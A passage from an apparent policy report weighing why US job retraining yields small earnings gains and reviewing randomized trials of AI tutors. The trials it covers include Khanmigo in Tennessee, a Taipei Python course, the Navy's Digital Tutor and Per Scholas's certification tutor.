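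Spending can't fully explain the small gains, though. By Heckman's rule, the extra $4,459 per person that Per Scholas spent should have raised pay by about $450 a year, but the actual gain was nearly $4,900. The national trial of Job Corps found no lasting gain for the average participant, although Heckman had earlier thought the program had proved itself, with a return of 8 to 9 percent. A program's return depends heavily on what happens to people between the offer of training and the new job.

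### Where programs lose people

Training raises someone's pay only if the person enrolls, finishes, learns the material, earns a credential that employers trust, gets hired and keeps the better job. Some people drop out at every step. The rates below are rounded from trials described earlier.

| Step | Share who get through | Left, of 100 people offered a place | Trial the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
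| Enroll | 75% | 75 | Job Corps |
| Stay to the end | 80% | 60 | WIA |
| Learn enough to earn a credential | 80% | 48 | TechHire and SWFI |
| Get a job in the field | 40% | 19 | WIA |

Suppose each of the 19 earns $5,000 more a year, roughly the gap between people inside and outside the target field in WorkAdvance's control group. The average gain for the 100 people offered a place is then $960, almost exactly the usual result. The match is partly luck, since the rates come from different programs and the calculation ignores people who would have trained anyway.

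The calculation is still useful for comparing improvements. If AI teaching were so good that everyone who enrolled earned the credential, 30 people would get jobs in the field and the average gain would be $1,500. If the teaching stayed the same and the hiring rate doubled, 38 people would get those jobs and the average gain would be about $1,900. Even perfect teaching would raise the average gain by only a little over half, assuming employers hired the additional graduates at the same rate.

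### Enrolling, and paying the rent

The main obstacle at the start is the lock-in effect, the income people lose while they train. Trainees in Trade Adjustment Assistance, for example, gave up roughly $10,000. Someone without savings may turn down a course that would raise their earnings later, or quit when the rent is due. Congress once paid trainees a living allowance. By 1965, according to LaLonde, unemployed trainees could draw it for up to 104 weeks, far longer than later programs allowed.

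The American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit that evaluates social programs, lists time, transportation, child care and the cost of the course as the other barriers. With Per Scholas and the University of Memphis, it developed tutoring software to prepare Per Scholas students for their certification exam. It says such software is available at any hour and can cost considerably less than human tutoring.

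Flexible hours are a strong argument for AI teaching, because someone who can study at night can keep a day job, which would reduce the lock-in effect. But flexibility doesn't help people who have no spare hours. *(404) Job Not Found* (Oduro and Akanegbu, 2026), a policy brief based partly on research with Black workers in Atlanta, describes people who want to learn AI skills but can't fit a course around everything else they must do to get by.

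An AI tutor also does not replace lost wages. According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, Anthropic would combine retraining with expanded income support and longer unemployment insurance if unemployment reached 10 percent.

AI might do more to help people find a program. *'I don't know if we're ready'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Bipartisan Policy Center commission counted more than 150 federal education and workforce programs with no common strategy. Deval Patrick, the former Massachusetts governor who co-chaired the commission, complained that people have to already know about the programs in their own part of the economy. An AI adviser with the eligibility rules for all of these programs could help, if people used it.

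### Learning more in less time

Most courses are short. LaLonde reports that classroom training for an occupation usually lasted less than 20 weeks, and that relatively few participants took a course long enough to earn a credential. A full year of community college raised the earnings of displaced workers in Washington State by 9 to 13 percent. A 20-week course might add about half of that, or $1,100 to $1,600 a year for someone who earns $25,000. That is close to what the trials find, so course length alone could explain much of why the gains are small.

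Supporters of AI tutoring hope to fit more learning into the same weeks. In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $750,000 in awards for tools that would help adults learn technical subjects faster and drop out less. Route Fifty's *Can AI Tutors Give the Nation’s Workforce a Competitive Edge?* reports the argument of the program's manager, Joshua Elliott, that tutoring works but one-to-one teaching is expensive, and that software could "drastically reduce the cost of high-quality tutoring". Elliott also worried that technology might change faster than people could retrain, even if enough of them were willing.

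AI could also help instructors keep courses up to date. Outdated courses are an old complaint. In the 1960s, officials worried that classroom training wasn't teaching what employers wanted, and they moved many trainees into on-the-job training. An instructor with an AI model could rewrite a lesson in an afternoon, but someone would still have to find out what local employers need.

More learning doesn't always lead to higher pay. Heckman describes a randomized trial of a summer program that gave 14- and 15-year-olds from poor families part-time jobs and remedial classes. It enrolled 4,800 teenagers in five cities, and their reading and math scores rose by half a grade. Three and a half years later, they were no more likely than the control group to be working or to have finished school. The trial is weak evidence about adults learning a trade, because it taught school subjects to teenagers.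 But it shows that a gain in test scores, the usual result in tutoring studies, can disappear before it affects anything else.

### Credentials that employers trust

A certificate helps only if employers believe it means something. Heckman's example is the GED, a test that lets dropouts earn a high school equivalency diploma. Among men in their late twenties and early thirties with the same years of schooling, those who had passed it earned no more than those who hadn't. Heckman argues that tests like this miss motivation and drive, which employers also care about. Completing a German apprenticeship, by contrast, shows an employer that the person can stick with something for three years. If Heckman is right, a course that AI makes quick and easy to finish could produce a less valuable certificate, even if students learn just as much.

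OpenAI has made the largest promise about credentials. In *Expanding economic opportunity with AI*, it announced in September 2025 that it would certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030, and that people could prepare with ChatGPT and take the test without leaving the app. In a policy paper the following month, OpenAI (2025) argued that the certificates will let employers "hire with trust". The idea is reasonable, because an employer can't easily tell from a résumé whether someone uses AI well. Walmart and John Deere are partners, and a certificate that large employers relied on when hiring could be worth a lot.

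Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, admitted that reskilling programs "have a mixed record", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to Launch Jobs Platform and Certification Program Focused on AI Skills*. She said the company had studied what worked and what didn't.

The first certification courses opened in December 2025. When OpenAI announced them, it cited research showing that workers with AI skills earn about 50 percent more than those without. That gap doesn't measure how much a short course would raise pay, because people with AI skills differ from other workers in many ways. The first version of Hyman and colleagues' study found smaller gains for trainees who aimed for AI-intensive jobs.

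By September 2026 more than 4 million people had engaged with material from OpenAI Academy, OpenAI's free learning platform, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026). That is far more people than a typical training program reaches, but the figure doesn't measure whether they got better jobs. OpenAI said the most valuable part of its training was giving people time to try the tools on their own work, alongside peers and with coaching from its mentors. It is now adding more human teachers by training staff at schools and community groups to lead workshops.

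Much of the new money pays for teaching people about AI, rather than for AI that teaches an occupation. The US Labor Department and the National Science Foundation are backing TechAccess: AI-Ready America, which would put up to $224 million into as many as 56 state and territory hubs, according to Digital Watch's *US agencies launch national AI workforce initiative*. In Britain, OpenAI gave £1 million in November 2026 to help the King's Trust, a youth charity, teach AI skills to up to 25,000 young people, especially those out of work and education. If the program reaches all 25,000, that is £40 each, which by Heckman's rule would raise their pay by £4 a year, though the charity may add its own money.

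### Getting hired, and keeping the job

In the calculation above, the largest loss is at hiring. Rachel Lipson, who advised the Biden administration on its semiconductor program, lists several reasons why young people might not get hired, according to Work Shift. They may lack skills, fail to find the right employer, or cost more than they can yet produce, or there may be too few jobs. Training helps with a lack of skills, but Lipson warns that it can't make up for a fall in entry-level hiring. That fall may already be under way. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed work, although the research behind that figure couldn't establish that AI was the cause.

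AI matching is meant for people who have useful skills but haven't found the right employer. Heckman's paper gives some reason to think matching matters, since a typical man held seven jobs in his first ten years of work, and about a third of his wage growth in that time came from changing employers. But Heckman thought good matches take trial and error and that no test could identify them in advance. An algorithm that learned from millions of past hires might do better than a test.

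OpenAI plans a jobs platform that would use AI to match employers with workers who have AI skills. The announcement did not include a launch date, but a spokesperson said the platform could be ready by mid-2026 (Fortune, 2025).

The biggest new effort outside government is RAISE US, a nonprofit that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched in June 2026 with more than $500 million. It is starting with Utah, Arkansas, Maryland and Connecticut, and will spend most of its budget on pilot programs, according to The Next Web (2026). One pilot is Arkansas LAUNCH, an AI-powered career-planning platform. In Maryland, RAISE US will test incentives for companies to retrain workers and move them to new roles, according to the Maryland Governor's Office. It also has a $1 million partnership on state AI policy with the National Governors Association (*NGA,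 RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership*).

The company incentives may be more promising than the AI platform, because workers who retrain with their current employer don't have to find a new job. Apprenticeships have the same advantage. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* found that employer-led programs, especially apprenticeships, had the best results in federal records, but the study had no control group.

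$500 million would pay for about 38,000 training places at $13,000 a person, but 3.3 million Americans lost long-held jobs in the three years to December 2025. RAISE US can therefore do more good by finding out what works than by training people itself. Mark Skinner of the research group SSTI reports that RAISE US will measure success by whether workers "land and keep good jobs". That is the right measure if the pilots have control groups.

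Less is known about how AI might help people keep a better job. WorkAdvance staff stayed in touch with graduates after they started work, and an AI coach could do that cheaply for years. It could remind graduates to renew a license or suggest the next course, but it couldn't find one a babysitter when childcare fell through.

### Cheaper courses, same pay

AI could make training more cost-effective without increasing participants' earnings gains. If it halved the $13,000 cost and changed nothing else, the yield would double to about 15 percent, and the gains would repay the cost in six and a half years instead of 13. A program that now roughly breaks even would clearly pass a cost-benefit test, and the same budget would reach twice as many people. But each of them would still gain only $1,000 a year, and a laid-off worker who was $10,000 a year behind would still be $9,000 behind after training.

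Halving the cost would also be hard, because much of the money doesn't go to teaching. Someone who completes Year Up receives about $9,600 in stipends, roughly a third of what the program costs per participant. Programs also pay staff to recruit employers and help people through crises at home.

Programs could raise earnings by spending the savings on longer courses, but then the trainee's lost pay becomes the largest cost. Suppose a two-year course costs $10,000 a year to teach and the student gives up $25,000 a year in wages, for a total of $70,000. Halving the cost of teaching saves $10,000, while teaching the same material in one year saves $35,000. An AI tutor would therefore help displaced workers much more by shortening the course than by making it cheaper to teach.

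## Do people learn more from AI tutors?

An AI tutor can shorten a training course only if people learn faster with it. Most of the evidence on whether they learn more comes from schools. The trials there test generative AI tutors, which use a large language model to converse with the learner. Older intelligent tutoring systems track what a learner knows and choose the next problem, but can only show hints that people wrote in advance.

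### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khanmigo is the AI tutor of Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers online lessons and practice problems. It runs on OpenAI's technology and gives students hints and questions instead of answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested it in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. They believe their trial is the largest and longest of an AI tutor in public schools.

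The students were behind in math and already attended remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose which grades would spend those sessions on Khan Academy problems, with Khanmigo available with one click. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in most schools included math software without a chatbot.

On the district's regular math test, students in the chosen grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per school year than other students. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.08 moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. Human tutoring programs average gains of about 0.3, enough to reach the 62nd percentile, but intensive ones often cost several thousand dollars per student a year, compared with about $15 for Khan Academy with Khanmigo.

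The result is borderline statistically significant. Nearly all of the gain came in the second year, when students practiced more.

The AI may have contributed little to the gain. Students in the program averaged 10.8 hours of practice in the second year. Earlier research on Khan Academy without AI found average gains of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour, and 0.0086 in the most efficient classrooms. At those rates, 10.8 hours would bring a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations, and the actual second-year gain was 0.084. But the earlier research wasn't randomized and found that weaker students gain less per hour, so Khanmigo may still have helped somewhat.

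Students rarely used Khanmigo, though. Almost all of them tried it, but the median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39 percent of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts. Only one in seven messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to Khanmigo.

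In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers to cite a gain of 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of participation. The lower figures include students who improved enough to leave the remedial sessions and stopped using the program. But the 0.14 estimate assumes that those students kept no benefit after leaving, so it may be too high. It also covers the whole program, including the practice problems, so it doesn't show how much the chatbot added.

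### Python, English and help for human tutors

Three other trials used AI differently. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a five-month Python course in Taipei that used a chatbot. The World Bank supported a six-week after-school program in Nigeria in which students learned English with ChatGPT and help from teachers. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes Tutor CoPilot, software that advises human tutors during online math sessions.

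| Trial | Learners | AI | Control group | Test, taken without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei | 770 high school students | GPT-4o | Same course and chatbot, problems in a fixed order | Written exam with no devices |
| Nigeria | First-year secondary students from nine schools | GPT-4 | Students without a place in the program | Pen-and-paper test |
| Tutor CoPilot | 1,013 children in grades 3 to 6 | A language model adapted to experienced teachers' methods | Children whose tutors lacked the tool | Short quiz after each session |

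The Taipei trial tested a way to choose each student's next problem. Both groups had the same chatbot, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot helps. The control group worked from easy problems to hard ones. For the other group, software estimated each student's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling. As the student worked, a language model read the code and chats and counted serious attempts, ignoring resubmissions that only fixed a typo. The software then updated its estimates, simulated many possible sequences of problems, and picked the next difficulty level from the best one.

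Students with the personalized order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, which would move an average student to the 56th percentile. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Chung and colleagues equate the average gain to six to nine months of schooling. That estimate is generous because it compares a gain on an exam on the course material with the yearly progress students make on much broader tests.

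The Nigerian students did better in English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. According to a World Bank account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the AI virtual tutor*, they also did better on their end-of-year school exams, and girls seemed to gain more than boys. But these students got six extra weeks of English with a teacher in the room, and the control group didn't, so the trial can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of more lessons. The students were also fairly keen, since only about half of those eligible had expressed interest in joining.

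Tutor CoPilot is an AI tool that suggests replies to human tutors, such as an example, a simpler question or some encouragement, which they can edit before using. In a two-month trial, children whose tutors had the tool passed 66 percent of their end-of-session quizzes, compared with 62 percent for other children. The gain was largest for children with low-rated tutors, who passed 65 percent with the tool and 56 percent without it. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year. The quizzes covered the lesson the child had just finished, and the trial wasn't set up to measure state test scores. This approach might still be useful in training programs, because it could let less experienced instructors teach nearly as well as good ones.

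### Doing better with AI, and then without it

When people take a test with AI, their scores measure what they and the software can do together, so scores can improve a lot even if they learn nothing.

In a 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, high school students practiced math with GPT-4, either as a plain chatbot or as a tutor restricted to giving guidance. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, students with the plain chatbot solved more practice problems but then did worse on an exam without AI. The restricted tutor avoided that harm. Practice scores alone would have made the plain chatbot look effective.

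AI can affect adults differently. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. Two-thirds, chosen at random, got a then-unreleased AI drafting assistant built by Google. Patent attorneys at another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. The assistant raised draft quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, and lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained the most.

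After 90 days, all the lawyers reviewed a patent application without AI. Those who had used the assistant did about 0.32 standard deviations better than the control group. The gain was 0.45 for lawyers with at least seven years' experience, while less experienced lawyers had no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports more strong results and more weak ones among these less experienced lawyers. David Autor, the MIT economist who led the research, called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*. On this view, people need a basic understanding of the work before they can learn from what the AI produces.

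The evidence for that explanation is weak. Only 24 less experienced lawyers took the test without AI, and just 7 of them were in the control group. With groups that small, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations, as large as the gain among the experienced lawyers. The trial therefore can't rule out that the less experienced lawyers learned just as much. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every task (Nordqvist 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). Google paid for the study and employed Autor's six co-authors, and the firms do patent work for Google.

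How people use AI may matter as much as how experienced they are. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people using an unfamiliar programming library. Those who handed the coding over entirely worked somewhat faster but didn't learn the library. The researchers identified six ways of working with AI, three of which kept people thinking and still led to learning. Daniel Schwarcz, who helped run a trial with law students at the University of Minnesota, said in an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used AI early on did better later, even without it.

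Workers will have AI on the job, and those who produce better drafts with it are worth more to an employer today. But their skill without AI also matters. Certification exams usually test people without it, and someone has to notice when the software is wrong, for example when a polished patent claim protects the wrong invention. And if the software lets anyone do the work, employers have little reason to pay more to someone who trained for it.

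### What makes a tutor work

Withholding answers seems to matter, since it was the main difference between the harmful and harmless versions of the tutor in the Bastani trial. But it isn't enough to make students think. Some Tennessee students replied "idk" to Khanmigo's questions or demanded the answer. The Taipei researchers tried several teaching styles for their chatbot, all of which withheld direct answers, and found no meaningful difference in exam scores between the styles.

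Choosing the next problem well has better support, because the Taipei trial isolated its effect and measured it on an exam taken without AI. Problems that are too easy waste time, and problems that are too hard make people give up. Personalized order seems to have kept students trying, since those who received it spent longer on the platform and made more attempts, although they completed the same number of problems. Chung and colleagues estimate that this extra effort explains nearly all of the gain. They caution that effort was not randomly assigned, so the students who tried hardest may have differed in other ways.

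A language model can explain a student's particular mistake, while older software could only mark the answer wrong and show a standard hint. In a trial at five British secondary schools, human tutors checked each AI-drafted message before sending it, and students learned at least as much as they did from human tutors working alone. In a small experiment in one class in the same Tennessee district, Oreopoulos and colleagues found that AI help made students more accurate on the next question, but the effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

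None of this helps unless people spend time practicing. The Tennessee schools got about 30 minutes of practice a week by building it into a compulsory session. Where use depends more on the student, it can be very low. When researchers tested an AI reading tutor in two other districts, schools expected children to use it for an hour a week, but children used it for about two minutes in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Carly Robinson, one of the researchers, said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that students never used it enough to show whether it works. Assigning human tutors to encourage the children increased use but didn't raise achievement.

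A trial of Khan Academy in India supports this. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, conclude that the main obstacle is getting schools to organize regular, productive use, rather than the technology or the content.

### Why short trials look better

Some AI tutors have done far better than Khanmigo. Harvard undergraduates learned about twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-designed physics class. In Ghana, students at eleven schools used a math tutor on WhatsApp twice a week and gained about 0.36 standard deviations, several times the gain in Tennessee.

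These results may be right for the people and lessons involved. But in both trials the researchers made sure that students worked with the tutor, and the Harvard students took the test immediately afterward, which favors remembering what they had just seen. Interest in new software also usually fades within weeks. Harvard students are used to studying hard, and the Tennessee students were in remedial classes because they had fallen behind.

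Small trials can also exaggerate effects by chance. Chung and colleagues looked at 44 studies of ChatGPT and learning from an earlier review. Of these, 31 lasted eight weeks or less, and a typical group had about 36 students. With two groups of that size, the measured gain has to reach nearly half a standard deviation before researchers can confidently distinguish it from chance. If the true gain is 0.1 standard deviations, only small trials that overestimate it several times over will find a clear benefit. Trials that find a clear benefit are also more likely to be published, so an average of published results will tend to be too high.

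The Tennessee trial also had weaknesses, including models that are now old and a control group that often used other software, which makes the program's advantage look smaller than it would against no software. But it is closer than the short trials to what happens when a public agency buys a tutor and offers it to everyone.

### From schoolchildren to adults with bills to pay

These results carry over to adult retraining only partly. They show that well-designed software can help people learn math or programming, and that a plain chatbot can hinder learning. They don't provide a figure that applies to a 45-year-old who has lost a warehouse job.

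Students in Tennessee practiced because their school had scheduled it. Adults have less time, and nobody can make them attend a daily session, so they will find it easier to skip practice after a shift or when they have children to put to bed. If the students' 30 minutes of practice a week depended on a compulsory class, a tutor that adults use at home on their own may achieve less than it did in Tennessee.

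Motivation could work in the other direction. The Taipei students could earn a government certificate that counted toward college applications, and an adult training for an occupational certificate has a similar reason to persist. But the analysis covers only 770 of the 1,047 students who joined the course. The researchers excluded the rest because they dropped out, cheated, or took a different version of the course. They found no significant difference in how many students each group lost, so there is no sign that a personalized order reduced quitting, a major problem in adult programs.

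People who change occupation are also beginners, and the evidence about beginners is mixed. Beginners gained the most in Taipei, but the least experienced patent lawyers may have gained nothing. The tools probably explain part of the difference. The Taipei software set problems for students to solve, while the lawyers' assistant helped them finish a draft. A trainee probably needs a tool like the one in Taipei. Neither trial tested practical skills such as welding or drawing blood.

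Even if an adult program matched the Taipei result, the added effect on pay would be small. In the earlier calculation, 80 percent of people who finished a course earned a credential. If the credential depends on an exam, a gain of 0.15 standard deviations would raise that share to about 84 percent. With everything else unchanged, the average pay gain per person offered a place would rise from $960 to about $1,010 a year.

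A shorter course would help more, but none of these trials measured whether AI lets people reach the same level in fewer hours. The Taipei students who learned more also spent more time practicing.

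## Has AI teaching helped adults train for jobs?

The best evidence that software can shorten job training comes from the US Navy. In 2012, twelve sailors who had spent 16 weeks with a computer tutor competed against graduates of a 35-week classroom course and against technicians with almost ten years' experience. They easily beat both groups on most tests. Specialists had built the tutor by hand, years before generative AI. Results from newer tools and civilian learners are more modest, partly because many adults with access to the software don't use it.

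### How the Digital Tutor worked

DARPA paid for the system, called the Digital Tutor, because the Navy's information technology (IT) technicians couldn't solve enough of the problems on their ships. About 2,000 new sailors a year took the Navy's basic course for IT technicians, but ships still sent some 5,000 problems a year to civilian experts on shore. DARPA wanted a 16-week course that would make a beginner as good as someone with years of experience.

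*Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) describes how the developers began by auditioning IT experts as tutors. Each expert tutored a student for half an hour, and the developers chose 24. Those experts taught the course to a small group of sailors, almost entirely one to one, while the developers recorded every conversation. For each topic, an engineer and usually one of its tutors then turned the teaching into software. Hiring the tutors and running the human-taught course took about half the project's money.

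Sailors using the finished tutor worked on a real network running the same software as Navy ships. The tutor explained a concept, then set a problem that required it. As the sailor worked, the program estimated what they understood from their commands and clicks, and used that estimate to choose the next problem or explanation. It also held a typed conversation with the sailor, asking why a step had worked or what would follow from it. It rarely gave a correct answer or a direct hint, and if the sailor made a careless mistake, the exercise went on until they found it. The program called a human instructor when it couldn't handle the conversation.

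Everyone spent about a week on each topic, and people who finished early got harder problems. A typical day had six hours with the tutor and two hours in a study hall, where a Navy instructor worked with about five students. Over 16 weeks, that comes to about 480 hours with the tutor. By comparison, the Tennessee students who used Khan Academy practiced for 10.8 hours in their second year.

### The Navy's test

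Fletcher and Morrison evaluated the tutor independently of its developers. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, and compared 12 people from each group. In the troubleshooting test, teams of three sailors worked on problems that ships had sent to shore for help, and Navy experts scored each solution.

| | Digital Tutor, 16 weeks | Classroom course, 35 weeks | Experienced technicians |
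|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting problems attempted | 140 | 87 | 100 |
| Problems solved | 104 | 33 | 52 |
| Harmful changes left behind, per problem | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Written test, out of about 350 | 272 | 164 | 132 |
| Security exercise, share of points | 44% | 45% | 69% |

On the written test, the Digital Tutor sailors scored 3.5 standard deviations above the classroom graduates and 3.1 above the technicians. In troubleshooting, they scored 8.0 above the graduates and 4.2 above the technicians. By comparison, the personalized Python course in Taipei raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations. Fletcher's *About this Workshop* (2017) puts the average effect of digital tutors at about 0.75 standard deviations in the 39 evaluations he considers properly aligned.

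The gap of 8.0 standard deviations is so large partly because it compares teams. An effect size divides the difference between groups by the spread of scores, and the average of three people varies less than one person's score. If each team were a random mix of people, the same gap would be about 4.6 standard deviations between individuals. With only four teams in each group, the spread is also a rough estimate. An earlier test in 2010 avoided both problems. Twenty sailors who had used an unfinished version of the tutor for seven weeks and 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course solved problems individually. The Digital Tutor group scored 1.9 standard deviations higher.

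The gap was smaller on a measure that was hard to bias. Navy experts interviewed each person for 20 to 30 minutes without knowing which course they had taken, and rated the Digital Tutor sailors 0.9 standard deviations above the classroom graduates. Even this smaller gap would move an average student to the 81st percentile, and the Digital Tutor sailors had trained for less than half as long.

Participants were not randomly assigned to groups. The classroom graduates were the first 12 in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam and finish, and commanders had chosen the technicians as especially capable. Both choices should have made the comparison groups stronger, and those groups also scored slightly higher on the military's aptitude test. But the 12 Digital Tutor sailors came from two classes of 20, and if staff picked the best students, the results overstate the tutor's benefit.

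A bigger concern is that the test closely matched the course. The developers built the tutor around the problems that technicians face on ships, and the troubleshooting exercise tested the same kind of problems. The last 16 weeks of the classroom course prepared people for civilian certifications, using mostly Microsoft and Cisco material. The technicians hadn't studied recently, and those on large ships often specialize in one area. A test that resembles the job is the right one for job training, but scores on it also depend on whether a course covered the right material, so they don't show how much the tutor's way of teaching contributed.

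Several results suggest that the quality of the material mattered more than the computer. The Navy's standard course was already computer-based and self-paced, and it was poor. On a written test in 2010, its graduates averaged 63 points, the school's instructors averaged 96, and sailors with four weeks on the Digital Tutor averaged 126. Sailors taught by human experts also beat experienced technicians by 2.1 standard deviations on the written test. Later, the Digital Tutor sailors scored slightly higher than the human-taught ones on the parts of the test that both had taken, though the difference could be due to chance.

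The Digital Tutor had no good human tutor to copy for security. The Navy recalled the project's main security expert shortly after the human-taught course began, and his replacements taught much of the topic through lectures. In the security exercise, the Digital Tutor sailors did no better than the classroom graduates, and the technicians scored higher than both.

DARPA also chose a course with plenty of room for improvement. In its review, the agency looked for critical jobs where commanders at every level agreed that the training needed fixing. A tutor would probably add less to a course that already works.

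### The veterans' pilot

The Department of Veterans Affairs paid for an 18-week civilian version of the course and tried it with 100 veterans, in five groups of 20. Their average age was 30. Nearly half had no education beyond high school, few had any IT background, and only 11 percent had full-time jobs. Fletcher reports that 97 finished and that 97 percent of the 86 who looked for work found it, at an average salary of $73,000 (the median, according to the 2014 report). That was about what a network administrator with three to five years' experience earned, and is roughly $100,000 in today's dollars.

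Counting everyone who started makes the result only a little less impressive. If the 17 people who didn't finish, didn't look for work or didn't find a job had earned nothing, the average across all 100 would still be about $60,000.

The pilot had no control group, though, so nobody knows what these veterans would have earned without it. They averaged 87 on the military's aptitude test, which ranks people against a national sample of young adults, and people who score that high have better prospects than most jobseekers. But they had left the military about five years earlier on average, and most still had no job, so it is unlikely that nearly all of them were about to find well-paid IT work on their own.

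If the people who started the Digital Tutor course would have averaged $40,000 a year without it, their average gain was about $20,000, more than twice what Year Up achieved in its seventh year. If that estimate is roughly right, assigning places by lottery would have made this the most important result in job training. Even half that gain would have been clear in a trial of a few hundred people.

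### Why the tutor didn't spread

In October 2017, the institute and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held a workshop on whether digital tutors were ready to train the country's technical workers. *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise* (Fletcher, 2017) reports that the participants agreed the tutors were ready, and that a general at the workshop said the Air Force was assessing them. But nothing like the Digital Tutor became a normal part of public job training.

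Fletcher and Morrison had already identified the most likely reason, which is money. The tutor was expensive to build and, at the time, expensive to run. The builder pays up front, while the return comes gradually and often goes to someone else. Fletcher and Morrison cite an estimate that classroom training cost about 62 percent more per sailor than the Digital Tutor, but most of the difference is the cost of the seven years of on-the-job training that classroom graduates would need to catch up. The fleet gets those savings, not the school that pays for the software. Public retraining has the same problem, because a community college would buy the tutor while its graduates and the tax authorities would get most of the benefit.

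Another obstacle is that hand-built tutors go out of date. The Navy's test ran on Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014, the year of Fletcher and Morrison's report. Updating the tutor takes people who understand the subject, the software and tutoring. Fletcher and Morrison doubted that teachers without programming skills could do it.

Generative AI should make some of this much cheaper. In 2014, Fletcher and Morrison thought a tutor that could hold a full conversation was out of reach, but any chatbot can now do it. Language models can also write most of the code. However, the developers spent much of their effort finding out what expert technicians know, choosing good problems, and testing each part of the course on students until it worked. A company that skips those steps and adds a chatbot to an existing course would probably get results closer to Khanmigo's than to the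 Navy's.

### A tutor that half the learners didn't use

The best test of an AI tutor with civilian jobseekers took place at Per Scholas, whose IT training had already raised pay in two randomized trials. Per Scholas developed the tutor with the University of Memphis and the American Institutes for Research (AIR). The tutor prepares people for the problem-solving questions on the exams of CompTIA, an industry body whose certificates many IT employers recognize.

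AIR's *Intelligent Tutoring Increases Workforce Certification Rates by 25%* (2026) reports on a trial of an AI tutor with 2,543 learners in 134 class groups. Learners with access to the tutor were 25 percent more likely to earn their CompTIA certificate within a month of finishing the course. Access had no effect on whether people completed the course or earned further certificates.

That 25 percent is a relative increase. For example, if 40 of every 100 learners in the control group earned the certificate within a month, about 50 of every 100 with access did. Some of the gain may come from people passing sooner. AIR's *Boosting Readiness for Tech Careers with Intelligent Tutoring* reports that Per Scholas's usual certification rate is 80 percent, and a 25 percent increase from there would mean that everyone passed. The control group's one-month rate must therefore have been lower, and some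 control learners probably earned the certificate after the first month. Earning it sooner is still useful to people who are applying for jobs.

Nearly half of the learners with access to the tutor never opened it, according to a Work Shift article by Samia Amin of AIR and Tamara Johnson of Per Scholas. They write that learners preferred tools they already knew and weren't resisting the tutor. Those who used it logged in about six times for 22 minutes each, a little over two hours in total.

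Amin and Johnson also write that people who used the tutor were more likely to pass. This is weak evidence that the tutor helped, because motivated students are more likely both to try extra software and to pass the exam. The trial's result is much stronger evidence because it counts everyone who had access to the tutor, whether or not they used it.

If the tutor did nothing for people who never opened it, it must have raised certification among users by almost 50 percent. That is a large effect for two hours of practice, but it could be right, since the tutor focused on one type of exam question and a little practice on an unfamiliar type can help a lot. However, AIR's summary gives no margin of error, so the true effect may be smaller.

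We don't yet know whether the tutor helped anyone get a job, since AIR's June 2026 summary lists the trial's employment and earnings results as still to come. Per Scholas also planned a course in which 150 people who had not succeeded the first time would try again with the tutor. It has since introduced Azari, a set of AI assistants that provide practice quizzes and study guides, according to Per Scholas' *A School Where AI Is an Asset to Education, Not a Threat*.

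### An AI coach as part of class

Per Scholas tested Coach, an AI career-coaching tool from the nonprofit CareerVillage, in two pilots with more than 300 learners. Some learners could use Coach when they liked, while for others it was part of weekly professional development classes from the start of their training. Per Scholas reports that 92 percent of the second group used the tool, and that 89 percent of its cybersecurity learners earned a certificate.

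The 92 percent figure is more useful. It suggests that people used the tutor so little partly because of scheduling, as with Khan Academy in Tennessee. But when a tool is part of a weekly class, using it is little different from attending. The figure doesn't show whether people kept using Coach after class, or after they graduated and were looking for work with nobody scheduling their time.

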